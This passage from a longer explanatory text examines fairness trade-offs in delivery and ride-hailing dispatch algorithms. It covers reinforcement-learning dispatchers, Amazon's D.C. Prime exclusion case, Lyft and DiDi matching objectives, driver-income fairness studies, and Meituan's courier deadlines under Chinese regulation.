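In the constructed depot example, the bonus for far deliveries was fixed, and the best plan jumped from one extreme to the other. Here the bonus goes to whichever region is currently behind, and it switches regions as soon as the far one catches up, so nobody has to find the exact trade-off rate between near and far deliveries.

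However, the new rewards do not add up to the original score. If two equal regions take turns having the lower service rate, every accepted order earns the bonus, and the fairness part of the total is about twice what the formula gives. Training therefore pushes towards even service somewhat harder than the stated α implies. Still, across four simulated settings, training with the new rewards raised the overall service rate by 6 to 20 percentage points and the lowest regional rate by 3 to 20, compared with training on the rates themselves.

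### How the learner anticipates distant orders

The training method, deep Q-learning, estimates the reward each available action will lead to over the rest of the day. A small neural network produces the estimates from the time, the customer's region and distance from the depot, the vans' return times, the extra driving each van would need, and each region's acceptance rate so far. Early in training the dispatcher acts at random, and later it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each order, the method moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the situation at the next order.

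This lets a dispatcher hold capacity for orders that have not arrived yet. In an invented example, a van is about to return at 11 am when an order arrives from the near region. Accepting it earns 0.5, and the network estimates that the rest of the day will earn 150. Refusing it earns nothing but leaves the van more free time, which raises the estimate to 151, because on most training days several far orders came in before noon and could share one trip. The totals are 150.5 and 151, so the dispatcher refuses the near order.

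The network learned from 1,500 simulated training days to estimate the usual value of having a van free at 11 am, but it does not forecast demand from any particular distant customer. The estimate matters most for a distant region, where a single order rarely justifies the drive but a group of orders might.

### What the fairness term cost

Chen and colleagues built two cities, one for each of Amazon's reasons. In the first, two regions place 250 orders each, but the depot stands in the middle of one of them. In the second, the depot is halfway between the regions, but one places 100 orders and the other 400. The researchers ran each city with three vans and with five, and tested the trained dispatchers on 500 simulated days. The table gives the change from a dispatcher with α = 0 to one with α = 0.5:

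| City | Vans | Orders served per day | Rate in disadvantaged region | Rate in other region | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant region | 3 | 231.8 → 219.6 | 27% → 43% | 66% → 45% | 5.3% |
| Distant region | 5 | 342.9 → 341.1 | 61% → 66% | 76% → 71% | 0.5% |
| Sparse region | 3 | 248.5 → 233.1 | 5% → 46% | 62% → 47% | 6.2% |
| Sparse region | 5 | 369.8 → 348.3 | 59% → 66% | 78% → 71% | 5.8% |

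In the third row, the efficiency-only dispatcher served very few orders in the sparse region. Adding the fairness term raised the service rate there ninefold but reduced total orders served by 6.2%. The shift between regions was larger than that net loss, since the sparse region gained about 41 orders a day and the busy one lost about 56.

The last row is harder to defend because the sparse region already had a 59% service rate, and serving about 7 more orders there meant serving about 28 fewer in the busy region. An operator could reasonably prefer a smaller α in that setting. Raising α above 0.5 brought no steady benefit, as both the overall rate and the lowest rate, averaged over the four settings, began to fluctuate.

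The fairness term also affected when in the day people could get a delivery. Under the efficiency-only dispatcher, residents of the disadvantaged region had to order early, because their chances of being served worsened from the second quarter of the day onwards. The fairness term helped them most in the last three quarters, when vans were scarcer.

These regional averages don't show how service varies between households. The network receives each customer's distance from the depot, so a dispatcher could raise the far region's rate by accepting orders from its nearer edge while still refusing people at the outer edge. Chen and colleagues report service by region and by time of day, so their results don't rule this out. Smaller regions would help, but their expected order counts would be less reliable. If a region is expected to produce 100 orders but produces 80, each acceptance adds 1.25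 points to its rate, while the reward credits only 1.

### Quotas, reserved vans and fixed bonuses

A company might prefer a rule that managers can explain in a sentence. Chen and colleagues tested a quota that accepts every feasible order for the first half hour, then refuses orders from any region whose acceptance rate has reached a cap. In the distant-region city with three vans, the best cap was 25%. With that cap, the quota served 121.5 orders a day and treated the two regions almost equally, serving 24% and 25% of their orders. The learned dispatcher served far more of the orders in both regions, 43% and 45%.

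The quota did badly because it depends only on past acceptances. Below the cap, it accepts orders as they arrive, regardless of how much driving they need, so a van can spend the morning on awkward deliveries and be unavailable for easier ones later. The comparison is somewhat unfair to quotas, though, because much of the learned dispatcher's advantage came from choosing convenient orders, which the efficiency-only version also did. A quota combined with a learned choice of orders might have performed much closer to the learned dispatcher, but the researchers did not test this.

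Reserving vans for the disadvantaged region also failed, because a reserved van cannot serve the other region even when it is free. With five vans in the distant-region city, reserving one gave a service rate of 10% in the disadvantaged region and 92% in the other, while reserving four gave 65% and 17%. No split brought both regions above 30%.

A fixed bonus was more competitive. In the sparse-region city with five vans, the researchers gave the learner a reward of 1.5 for each order from the sparse region and 1 for each order from the busy one. This served more customers in total than the moving bonus and achieved a higher minimum rate, but the fixed bonus did significantly worse in the distant-region city. It also requires the designer to know beforehand which region the dispatcher will neglect and to find the right bonus size by trial. With four candidate values for each of ten regions,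 there would be about a million combinations to try.

An operator could also move the depot. In the sparse-region city with three vans, an operator using the efficiency-only dispatcher would have to put the depot inside the sparse region to serve that region well, and would then lose many orders from the busy region. With the fairness term, the better sites were near or inside the busy region.

### Whether fairness pays for itself

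Chen and colleagues also argue that neglecting a region eventually loses money, because its residents stop ordering. They simulated a year in the distant-region city with five vans. At the end of each month, a region's orders rose or fell by the difference between its service rate and the rate its customers expected. If customers expect 70%, a region with a 61% service rate loses 9% of its orders the following month, and one with a 76% rate gains 6%.

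By the end of the year, the fairer dispatcher served more orders in total whenever customers expected 70% or more. At 60% or 65%, the efficiency-only dispatcher still served more. The result therefore depends on how customers react, which the researchers assumed rather than estimated from sales. They also chose the setting where fairness reduced orders the least, by 1.8 a day. In the sparse-region city with the same fleet, fairness reduced orders by 21.5 a day, which would be harder to recover. The argument is plausible, but a company would need its own data on lost customers before relying on it.

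### Amazon in 2016 and in Washington

In the two simulated cities, distance and density alone can leave a neighbourhood with little service, so an operator could exclude a largely minority area without holding any racial data. Chen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg article on the 2016 dispute over Amazon's same-day delivery, headlined "Amazon doesn't consider the race of its customers. Should it?" In May of that year, Retail Dive reported that Amazon had promised same-day delivery to all urban neighbourhoods after the outcry.

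In December 2024 the District of Columbia sued Amazon over two postal areas east of the Anacostia River, 20019 and 20020, which Hadero (2024), in *Lawsuit*, describes as predominantly Black. The Office of the Attorney General for D.C. alleges in *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* that in June 2022 Amazon stopped sending its own branded trucks there and left Prime deliveries to outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service, which it knew were often slower. About 48,000 Prime members in the two areas kept paying the full price, $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

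In 2021, more than 72% of Prime packages in ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 arrived within two days of checkout. By 2023, the share had fallen to 25% in 20019 and 24% in 20020, while it had risen to more than 74% across the whole District. Distance from a warehouse can hardly explain such a large drop, since the neighbourhoods' locations did not change.

Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) reports Amazon's reply that people had targeted its drivers in these areas and that it had changed the service solely to protect the drivers. The company also said that customers could always see at checkout when their orders would arrive, and it offered to work with the Attorney General's office to reduce crime. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024), a company source described carjackings and armed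 robberies of Amazon drivers in the two wards.

No source shows that Amazon used reinforcement learning to make the decisions in either dispute. The Attorney General's office calls the 2022 exclusion an internal company decision and does not mention an algorithm. The Washington case does show an operating rule with a legitimate aim producing a large geographic gap.

A rule like that could become a limit on a learned dispatcher's actions. If the company's trucks may not enter two postal areas, a fairness term in the reward cannot send them there, so someone has to reconsider the rule. Amazon told Smart Cities Dive that its safety measures include daytime-only delivery and the use of outside carriers. Daytime-only delivery might have protected drivers with less delay, though that depends on when and where the attacks happened.

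The choice of service measure would also matter. The simulated dispatcher's service rate counts accepted orders, and residents of the two areas could still place and receive orders, so there might have been no gap by that measure. But the share of packages arriving within two days differed by about 50 percentage points.

The Office of the Attorney General for D.C. alleged that Amazon kept advertising fast delivery to people in the excluded areas and told those who complained that the delays were "never on purpose". The office accepted that companies may change their operations to protect employees, but said they must tell customers if service will suffer. The claim did not directly concern either measure. Because the suit relied on the District's consumer protection law, the office did not have to show disparate impact, the legal theory that applies when a neutral practice harms a protected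 group more than others without adequate justification.

The two sides settled, so the delivery figures remain allegations. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026) reprints the Attorney General's announcement of 1 October 2026. Amazon agreed to pay $8.25 million, with $7.25 million going back to Prime members and $1 million to the District in penalties. Affected members recover nearly half of the fees they paid during the exclusion, which Amazon ended in April 2026. The settlement also includes safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions about Prime if Amazon excludes areas again. A company could presumably meet that condition with a clear notice and still deliver much more slowly to some neighbourhoods than to others.

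## Ride-hailing: total driver earnings and how they are shared

A ride-hailing dispatcher determines how much work each driver gets, so its reward affects drivers' incomes as well as passengers' waits. Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi have published the objectives of dispatchers they deployed. Both systems use reinforcement learning in the strict sense and aim to increase total driver earnings. Neither company reported how those earnings were divided among drivers.

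### Lyft's dispatcher

Every few seconds, Lyft's program matches the waiting riders with the free drivers in one batch. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain why this works better than serving riders one at a time. Suppose Driver A is three minutes from the first rider and ten from the second, while Driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. Sending Driver B, who is closer, to the first rider leaves Driver A for the second, and the two pickups take 12 minutes of driving in total, compared with 8 if the drivers are swapped.

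The program gives every possible pair a weight, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each driver and rider at most once. Since 2021, reinforcement learning has supplied the weights. It estimates a value for each place and time, which is what an average free driver there will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value is $225. The weight of a match is then

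> expected fare + (1 − chance of cancellation) × (discounted value at the destination − value at the current position)

In an invented example, an available driver is at a location with a value of $100. A $30 trip ends where the value is $75, and a $20 trip ends where it is $95. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the first trip is worth 30 + 75 − 100 = $5 and the second is worth 20 + 95 − 100 = $15, so the cheaper trip gets the higher weight.

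The program updates its estimates as it assigns trips. If it assigns the $20 trip, the starting position turns out to be worth 20 + 95 = $115, so the program raises its estimate of $100 by a small fraction of the difference. When a driver stays idle, the reward is zero and the estimate gradually falls. In Miami, the values began to rise above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when there were many riders and few drivers.

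Lyft tested the new algorithm by switching it on and off for everyone in a region. If only half the drivers had used it, both halves would have competed for the same riders. Lyft scheduled the on and off blocks in a partly random order and reversed the pattern the following week. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the blocks had to last more than four hours. The test ran for a month everywhere Lyft operates.

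The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of them current or former Lyft staff, also report higher earnings opportunities for drivers but give no figure for driver earnings in their results.

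### DiDi's dispatcher

DiDi's system, which *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* describes, repeats a similar calculation every two seconds. Its weight for a match is

> chance of completion × (a × fare + b × gain in value − c × pickup distance)

The program converts the fare, the gain in value and the distance to a common scale from 0 to 1. The values start at zero and depend only on location, and the program updates them every ten seconds. It therefore relies more on fares early in the day and shifts weight to the learned values later. In one city, the weight on fares, *a*, fell from 0.43 to 0.008 over the day, while the weight on learned values, *b*, rose from 0.57 to 0.992.

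DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, alternating every three hours with its existing short-sighted dispatcher. Total driver income rose 1.34% on average, weighted by call volume. Two cities supplied 86% of the calls, and income there rose 1.98% and 1.26%. In the other three, it changed +0.28%, +0.15% and −0.74%, so the unweighted average is only 0.58%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the modest gains to the strength of DiDi's existing matching method.

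DiDi launched the system fully in one large city in December 2021. A comparison with 36 other cities suggested that the system improved an undisclosed mix of measures by about 5.3%.

The test design also limits what either company could learn about individual incomes. A driver on an eight-hour shift works under both algorithms, so the driver's monthly income can't be attributed to either one. The companies could still have compared the spread of hourly earnings between blocks, but neither paper reports such a comparison.

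### Four drivers, one total

Suppose four drivers earn $800 between them on a typical day, and a new dispatcher raises the total to $810. That is a rise of 1.25%, close to DiDi's average. These are three of the ways it could happen:

| Driver | Before | Everyone gains | Gap widens | Gap narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $240 | $243 | $290 | $210 |
| B | $210 | $213 | $230 | $205 |
| C | $180 | $182 | $170 | $200 |
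| D | $170 | $172 | $120 | $195 |
| Total | $800 | $810 | $810 | $810 |

Maximising the total does not favour any of the last three columns. Lyft's state includes the driver's position, the time, the vehicle type, and nearby supply and demand, but not what the driver has earned, so Drivers A and D have the same state if they are free on the same corner in similar cars.

Chance in matching can alone produce large differences in drivers' incomes. In the simulations in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019), drivers who performed identically often earned vastly different incomes, and small changes in the settings shifted the income distribution a lot.

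### Fairness over a month

Each order goes to only one driver, so not every match can be fair. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed judging fairness over weeks or months, so that a driver can make up for a bad day later.

A month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city in 2016 covers 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The app sent the nearest driver to each job. The lower-earning half of drivers received 28% of the income, and the bottom tenth received almost nothing.

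The researchers replayed the month with other rules. Their main method is an optimisation repeated in every round, without reinforcement learning. It minimises

> λ × drivers' shortfalls + (1 − λ) × pickup distances

A driver's shortfall is the gap between the highest accumulated income of any driver and that driver's own income after the proposed match. Another version uses income per active hour. Income here means kilometres driven with a passenger minus kilometres driven to the pickup. The table shows changes from the nearest-driver rule, with inequality measured by an index that is zero when everyone has the same:

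| Rule | Total income | Inequality of totals | Inequality of hourly income | Pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total chooses first | −41.2% | −99.6% | −21.3% | +190.1% |
| Lowest hourly income chooses first | −41.9% | −69.1% | −96.9% | +193.5% |
| Pickup distance only (λ = 0) | +1.0% | +1.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Equal totals only (λ = 1) | +0.3% | −13.1% | −6.6% | −1.3% |
| Equal hourly income only (λ = 1) | −2.7% | +135.4% | +444.1% | +12.8% |
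| Equal hourly income and distance (λ = 0.5) | +1.0% | −3.1% | −0.8% | −4.4% |

The first rule made drivers' incomes almost perfectly equal by levelling down. It let the poorest driver take the best available job, however far away, so drivers spent much of their time travelling to passengers, and the median driver's income fell by 38%.

The fourth row appears to show no trade-off because its baseline, the nearest-driver rule, is weak. Compared with the same optimiser at λ = 0, aiming for equal totals cut inequality by about 14.5%, reduced total income by 0.7% and lengthened pickups by 3.4%. These losses are still small relative to the gain in fairness. However, the replay assumed that every ride takes the same time and that drivers accept every ride they are offered, and demand was so low that only about a fifth of the available drivers were busy.

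### Drivers who work different hours

One objection to equalizing total earnings is that drivers who work more should earn more. If one driver works 60 hours and another 20, and both end the week with $600, the first has earned $10 an hour and the second $30. In the replay, when the driver with the lowest total chose first, drivers who had been active longer did earn less per hour.

Comparing hourly earnings answers the objection, but an objective meant to equalise hourly income made it more than five times as unequal (fifth row of the table). The target was the best hourly rate any driver had reached, and it stayed in place after that driver went offline. A new order also raises the hourly average of someone who has worked five hours much more than that of someone who has worked fifty, so the optimiser kept assigning orders to newcomers. Drivers with more than about nine days of active time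 earned close to nothing per hour. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with those who are currently active and free.

Driver earnings also vary by hour. Shi, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assign*, divide a driver's earnings at each moment by the median driver's earnings in that hour, then average the result over the driver's active time. A night driver who makes $12 when the median is $10 scores 1.2, and so does a rush-hour driver who makes $24 when the median is $20.

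This measure seems fairer to people who choose their shifts, but it does not test whether pay differences between shifts are fair. If parents can drive only in badly paid hours, the measure will show no inequality between them and other drivers.

Shi and colleagues' dispatcher learns the value of each location from fares, much as DiDi's does. Its reward contains no fairness term, but it accounts for fairness when matching drivers to orders. It improves a draft assignment by passing orders along a chain of drivers, rejecting any change that would leave two neighbours in the chain with adjusted hourly earnings too far apart. It also guides idle drivers towards busier areas.

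The researchers tested it for 21 days in a simulator based on a major platform, with three cities. On weekdays in the largest city, total earnings were 18% higher and measured unfairness was 46% lower than with the nearest-driver rule. Across all the comparisons, total earnings rose by 7.7% to 29.1% and unfairness fell by 45.7% to 86.7%. But the rival methods did not look ahead, and none was the same system with the fairness check switched off, so the results don't show how much the check itself reduced total earnings.

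At least one large platform has deliberately made hourly pay unequal. In *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024) studied transaction records from a leading Asian ride-hailing company that they call Platform X. Drivers there earn points for the hours they spend carrying passengers, with more points at certain times of day. The app totals each driver's points over the last 30 days and tells drivers that a higher score brings higher priority for orders. The points formula is published, and nothing in the study suggests that the company learned it by reinforcement learning.

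Drivers favoured by the formula earned 8% more per hour. They received more requests, waited less between them, and had riders who cancelled less often. The researchers ruled out other explanations, such as faster driving or a better choice of location. This evidence is therefore more specific than that from the 2025 study of Chicago trips, which could not identify a single cause.

The company has a reason for the gap, since priority at busy times persuades drivers to work hours they would otherwise avoid. In the researchers' economic model, removing the preference while keeping fares fixed would cut platform revenue by 12.16%. If the company then adjusted its fares, they would rise by 7.79%. Another 10% of drivers would switch to flexible schedules and be 3.51% better off, while drivers who work long hours anyway, many from outside the city, would be worse off. Requiring equal hourly pay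 would therefore hurt riders and some drivers, though how much depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond to pay and fares.

### Putting the worst-off driver in the objective

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Long-Term Efficiency and Fairness in Ride-Hailing*, build fairness into the learning itself. They treat each driver as a separate learner who can take an order or move to a neighbouring area. The reward for an order is its price, and moving earns nothing. Training then maximises

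> (1 − λ) × the worst-off driver's expected income + λ × all drivers' expected income

The objective counts only total earnings when λ = 1 and only the worst-off driver's earnings when λ = 0. Each driver's policy receives that driver's income so far and the average and lowest incomes among nearby drivers. After every two simulated runs, the program finds the lowest earner and changes the shared policy in the direction that improves the objective. In practice, it uses the lowest-earning tenth of drivers instead, because a single driver's result is too erratic to learn from.

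The researchers simulated 500 drivers in four-hour periods, using real orders from Haikou, Chengdu and New York:

| Setting | Total income, λ = 1 → 0 | Average of bottom tenth, λ = 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, morning | 165,328 → 163,339 (−1.2%) | 103.4 → 130.1 (+26%) |
| Haikou, midday | 258,023 → 251,528 (−2.5%) | 123.0 → 155.6 (+27%) |
| Chengdu, morning | 66,915 → 67,110 (+0.3%) | 100.5 → 104.9 (+4%) |

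The price of fairness was small in all three, but the lowest-earning tenth of drivers in New York still earned only about 40% of the average.

In these simulations, higher total earnings usually went with better results for the worst-off drivers, which also gives some support to the view that efficiency helps everyone. On New York mornings, the bottom tenth of drivers averaged 5.8 under a dispatcher that only maximised the fares in each round. The learned system raised this to 103.4 with no fairness term in its objective, probably because it sent fewer drivers to places where they would be stranded. Its tie-breaking rule, which lets the lowest earner choose first when several drivers want the same order, may account for part of the gain. CVNet, another learned dispatcher without a fairness objective, also improved on the fare-maximising rule for the bottom tenth in eight of the nine settings.

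### How much of the past to remember

On a real platform, the running totals that a fair dispatcher needs in its state would keep growing, a problem that a four-hour simulation avoids. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows how quickly this growth becomes unmanageable.

Suppose a driver can earn up to $10 per step, and the dispatcher records each driver's total to the nearest $100. After 1,000 steps there are about 100 possible levels per driver, and after 10,000 steps about 1,000. With ten drivers, the number of combinations grows from about 10²⁰ to 10³⁰. A neural network doesn't need to visit every combination, but it keeps receiving totals larger than any in its earlier inputs.

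Their remedy is to let old earnings fade:

> remembered income = γ × previous remembered income + income in this step

The dispatcher remembers no income from earlier steps when γ is 0 and all of it when γ is 1. For any γ below 1, remembered income cannot exceed the highest income per step divided by 1 − γ, however long the system runs. In the example, the limit at γ = 0.99 is $1,000, or about ten levels per driver.

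Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simple simulation with ten people and two items to give out at each step. Two of the people consistently valued the items more, so maximizing efficiency alone would mean always choosing them. The reward combined the value of each allocation with the change in a welfare function, weighted at 90%. A learner with a perfect memory did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than one with no memory. Fading memories worked at every episode length, and γ = 0.99 worked well for both of the welfare functions tested.

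All the learners trained for a million steps, which is only 100 episodes at the longest episode length, so more training might have helped the learner with perfect memory. A designer could also try recording each driver's income relative to the average, which stays small as long as the dispatcher keeps incomes close together.

Fading memory also helps when people join late. If Alice has worked alone for ten steps before Bob arrives, a dispatcher that tries to equalise totals with a perfect memory gives Bob everything until he catches up. On a ride-hailing platform, every new driver would likewise get priority over veterans. *LLM-ODDR* (2025), a dispatcher that uses a language model and favours drivers with lower past earnings, could have this problem if it counts earnings from the day a driver joined.

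The right value of γ depends on how often the memory is updated. At 0.99, a payment loses half its influence after 69 steps. If a dispatcher makes a decision every two seconds, as DiDi's does, 69 steps take less than two and a half minutes. A half-life of one week would require a γ of about 0.999998, which would bring back very large totals. Updating the memory once a day is simpler, because a one-week half-life then requires a γ of only about 0.91.

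Someone still has to decide how quickly a platform may discount a driver's past earnings shortfalls. With a one-week half-life, a shortfall from four weeks ago counts for a sixteenth of its original amount. A driver who pays rent monthly could reasonably want a longer half-life.

### When riders cause the gap

Some income differences come from riders' choices rather than chance. On platforms such as Uber and Lyft, a rider sees the driver's name and photo after the match and can cancel free of charge within two minutes. Xu and Xu (2024), in *Exploring the Tradeoff Between System Profit and Income Equality Among Ride-hailing Drivers*, cite a 2017 report that Black drivers earned $13.96 an hour, against $16.08 for all others, and that women earned $14.26, against $16.61 for men. Xu and Xu attribute part of such gaps to discriminatory cancellations, especially at quiet times, when riders have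 plenty of drivers to choose from.

The model sorts drivers into types by location and by characteristics such as sex, age and race. For each combination of driver type and request type, it assumes a known probability that the rider will accept the match. The platform seeks to maximize both its expected profit and the number of completed matches per driver in the driver type where that number is lowest.

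In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 drivers each, and 100 riders request trips. Riders accept drivers from the first group 95% of the time and drivers from the second 80% of the time, and a rider who cancels leaves the platform. A platform that maximizes trips assigns every rider to the first group and completes 95 trips. To give both groups the same number of completed trips, it must assign about 46 riders to the first group and 54 to the second. Each group then completes about 43 trips, and the total falls by 8.6%.

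Xu and Xu solve one optimisation problem for profit and one for fairness, then assign drivers by drawing on both solutions in proportions the designer chooses. Even in the worst case, their better algorithm guarantees about 46% of the best possible result on each objective, multiplied by that objective's proportion. An even split therefore guarantees about 23% of the maximum for each. They report that experiments on real and synthetic data were consistent with their theory. The fairness objective measures matches rather than money, so a group that receives shorter trips could still earn less.

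The problem may also affect dispatchers that never use race or sex. Lyft's weight includes the chance of cancellation, and DiDi multiplies its whole weight by a chance of completion predicted from past trips. If riders cancel on some drivers because of their race or sex, and the prediction uses a driver's own record, the dispatcher will send those drivers fewer or worse orders. Neither company lists the inputs to its prediction. A platform could reduce the risk by predicting cancellations only from factors such as pickup distance and waiting time, though it would probably have a few more cancelled trips.

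## Food couriers: regulators and courts change what the algorithm may count

Food couriers, like ride-hailing drivers, depend on a dispatcher for work, but they also have a deadline on every order. Chinese regulators have pushed delivery companies to change how they calculate those deadlines and what happens to couriers who miss them. European courts and lawmakers have focused on the effects of such systems and on which decisions a human must make.

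### What Meituan's dispatcher optimises

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, describe the dispatcher of China's largest food delivery platform, where most of them work. Every 30 seconds, the program takes a city's new orders and assigns them to couriers. It first predicts the route each candidate would follow with the new order added. It then scores each candidate, with a time score for how late the order would arrive and a distance score for the extra travel. Finally, it searches for the set of assignments with the best total. In simplified form, it minimises

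> weight on lateness × minutes late + weight on distance × extra kilometres

The system handles more than 60 million orders a day, and in the lunch rush one courier may carry five at once.

This is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The program solves a new optimisation problem every 30 seconds, and unlike DiDi's dispatcher, the published version adds no learned value for the place where the courier will end up. The weights do adapt, though. Each objective, such as the on-time rate, has a target, which comes from past results in that city at that time of day plus an adjustment that managers can choose. The next weight is

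> γ × shortfall from the target + (1 − γ) × current weight

where γ is between 0 and 1, and the shortfall counts as zero once the system meets the target.

Suppose γ is 0.5, the weight on punctuality is 1, and the on-time rate is 2 points below its target. The next weight is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the rate then reaches the target, the weight halves at every step, to 0.75 and then 0.375, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would stay constant. Meituan's rule maintains the weight on an objective only while that objective falls short, so managers who want a steady weight have to set a target slightly beyond what the system can achieve. Targets based on past results may also tighten automatically, because each improvement raises the average used to set the next target. In five cities, the method raised the on-time rate by 0.33 percentage points and cut travel distance by 0.92%.

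Another part of the system accounts for risk by simulating different food preparation times and scoring each courier on a mix of the average result and the average of the worst results. It gives the worst results more weight during the lunch rush and in extreme weather. The risk here is late or inefficient delivery, and none of the scores that Liang and colleagues describe includes danger to the courier.

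Meituan does use a relative of reinforcement learning to predict routes. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Meituan's version gives each route a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as distance, time, complexity and the courier's habits, and assumes that

> probability of a route = e^(−cost of that route) ÷ sum of e^(−cost) over all candidate routes

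A route that scores one unit better is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the routes couriers actually took. The trained model predicts what couriers do, even when it is illegal or unsafe.

Researchers at Meituan and Tsinghua University have also applied ordinary reinforcement learning to food orders, in *A Matching Algorithm with Reinforcement Learning and Decoupling Strategy for Order Dispatching*, though the paper is not evidence that Meituan uses the method. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust a dispatcher's weights, as Meituan's formula above does. It recommends that operators monitor couriers' waits and workloads and have criteria for reverting to the previous system.

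Meituan has also used Lagrange multipliers, but to control spending. *A Framework for Multi-stage Bonus Allocation in meal delivery Platform* (2022) describes a test in five cities that set couriers' bonuses within a budget of 0.2 yuan per order. The researchers judged the results by cancelled orders and by compensation to restaurants for wasted food. The same technique could in principle keep a safety metric within a limit.

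Between 2019 and 2022, according to Liang and colleagues, the average delivery time fell by 20.96% and the distance per order by 23.77%, while each full-time courier came to deliver more than twice as many orders a day. Meituan's costs, which the paper links to payments to couriers, fell by $0.64 million a day, or about one cent per order at 60 million orders a day. Couriers did not necessarily earn less, since each delivered many more orders, but the benefits listed in the paper include neither couriers' earnings nor accidents.

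Meituan can change the objective quickly when it wants to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand surged and couriers were scarce, it tolerated late deliveries and made completing orders the goal instead of punctuality.

### How a deadline is computed, and how it shrank

Meituan sets a courier's deadline to the longest of four estimates, according to a company disclosure reported in Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). A machine learning model produces the first estimate from the details of the order and local supply and demand. The other three are called "protection times". One reflects the city's geography and traffic, another adds up how long each step of a delivery typically takes, and the last depends mainly on distance. If the model estimates 31 minutes and the protection times are 34, 36 and 33 minutes, the deadline is 36 minutes.

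The three protection times act as floors, which helps when the model underestimates delivery time, but they help less if they share its bias. An estimate of how long each step "typically takes" presumably comes from past deliveries, including those by couriers who were speeding.

In a hypothetical example, a trip takes 40 minutes for a courier who obeys the traffic laws and 35 for one who breaks them. If half the couriers break them, the recorded average is 37.5 minutes. A deadline set at that average makes every law-abiding courier late. Some of them start breaking the law to keep up, and the average falls towards 35.

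Something like this seems to have happened in China. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* reproduces parts of a 2020 investigation by the magazine *Renwu*. The longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. One courier in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and estimated that it saved five minutes each time. Another thought he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. Better routes and assignments also shorten deliveries, so the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from dangerous riding.

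The article caused a public outcry. Sheehan and Du (2022) recount in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that Meituan responded the next day by giving couriers eight minutes of flexible time, and that its rival Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer. Critics objected that Ele.me had passed the problem to its customers.

### The July 2021 guideline

On 26 July 2021, seven Chinese bodies led by the market regulator issued a guideline on food couriers. Platforms were not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers, but to choose moderate values for measures such as the number of orders and the on-time rate, and to relax deadlines "appropriately". Couriers doing normal work should earn at least the local minimum wage. After more than four hours of continuous deliveries, the system should warn the courier about fatigue and send no orders for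 20 minutes.

The rest rule is the easiest of these to program. A shield can check how long the courier has been working and block new orders regardless of the dispatcher's score, so nobody has to weigh rest against late meals.

A looser deadline changes the lateness term without removing it. An order that takes 38 minutes is two minutes late if the deadline is 36 minutes but on time if it is 40. The guideline does not define a moderate algorithm in numbers. A designer might reasonably base the deadline on the median courier's time instead of the fastest courier's, but in the example above the median would also fall once most couriers were speeding.

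The minimum wage constrains earnings, and whether a courier's pay meets it depends heavily on which hours count as work. A courier who earns 15 yuan in an hour, after 20 minutes of delivering and 40 of waiting, makes 15 yuan an hour if waiting counts and 45 if it doesn't. A company that counts only delivery time could meet the minimum without raising anyone's pay.

A separate regulation on recommendation algorithms also covered dispatching and required the platforms to file descriptions of their algorithms with China's internet regulator. Sheehan and Du report that Meituan describes choosing the longest of the four estimates in its public entry, while Ele.me rules out using the minimum delivery time in its own. An employee at one of the two companies told them that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. Alibaba's supermarket chain Hema (盒马) similarly says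 that its algorithm never aims for the shortest time and that it gives new couriers easier deliveries. The companies have made these commitments publicly, but outsiders can't check them without the weights or the delivery records.

### Points in place of fines

Meituan took about four years to abolish late fines, which directly reduced couriers' pay. According to 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, the company began in 2022 by moving its dedicated couriers to a system of service ratings. In December 2024 it started a trial in the city of Quanzhou, where freelance couriers lost points for late deliveries and earned them for punctual ones. A nationwide scheme modelled on driving-licence points followed. Couriers whose scores fall too low must take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

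The change replaces one term in the courier's pay, the fine for each late order, with a points penalty. As an invented example, suppose the fine was 5 yuan, and a courier now starts with 12 points, loses one for each late order, and at zero must miss a day that would have earned 300 yuan. The first eleven late orders cost nothing, and the twelfth costs 300 yuan. A courier with all 12 points can stop at a red light without losing money, but one with a single point left has far more reason to rush than before. The real scheme may be much gentler, depending on how many points couriers lose for a late order and how quickly they can earn them back.

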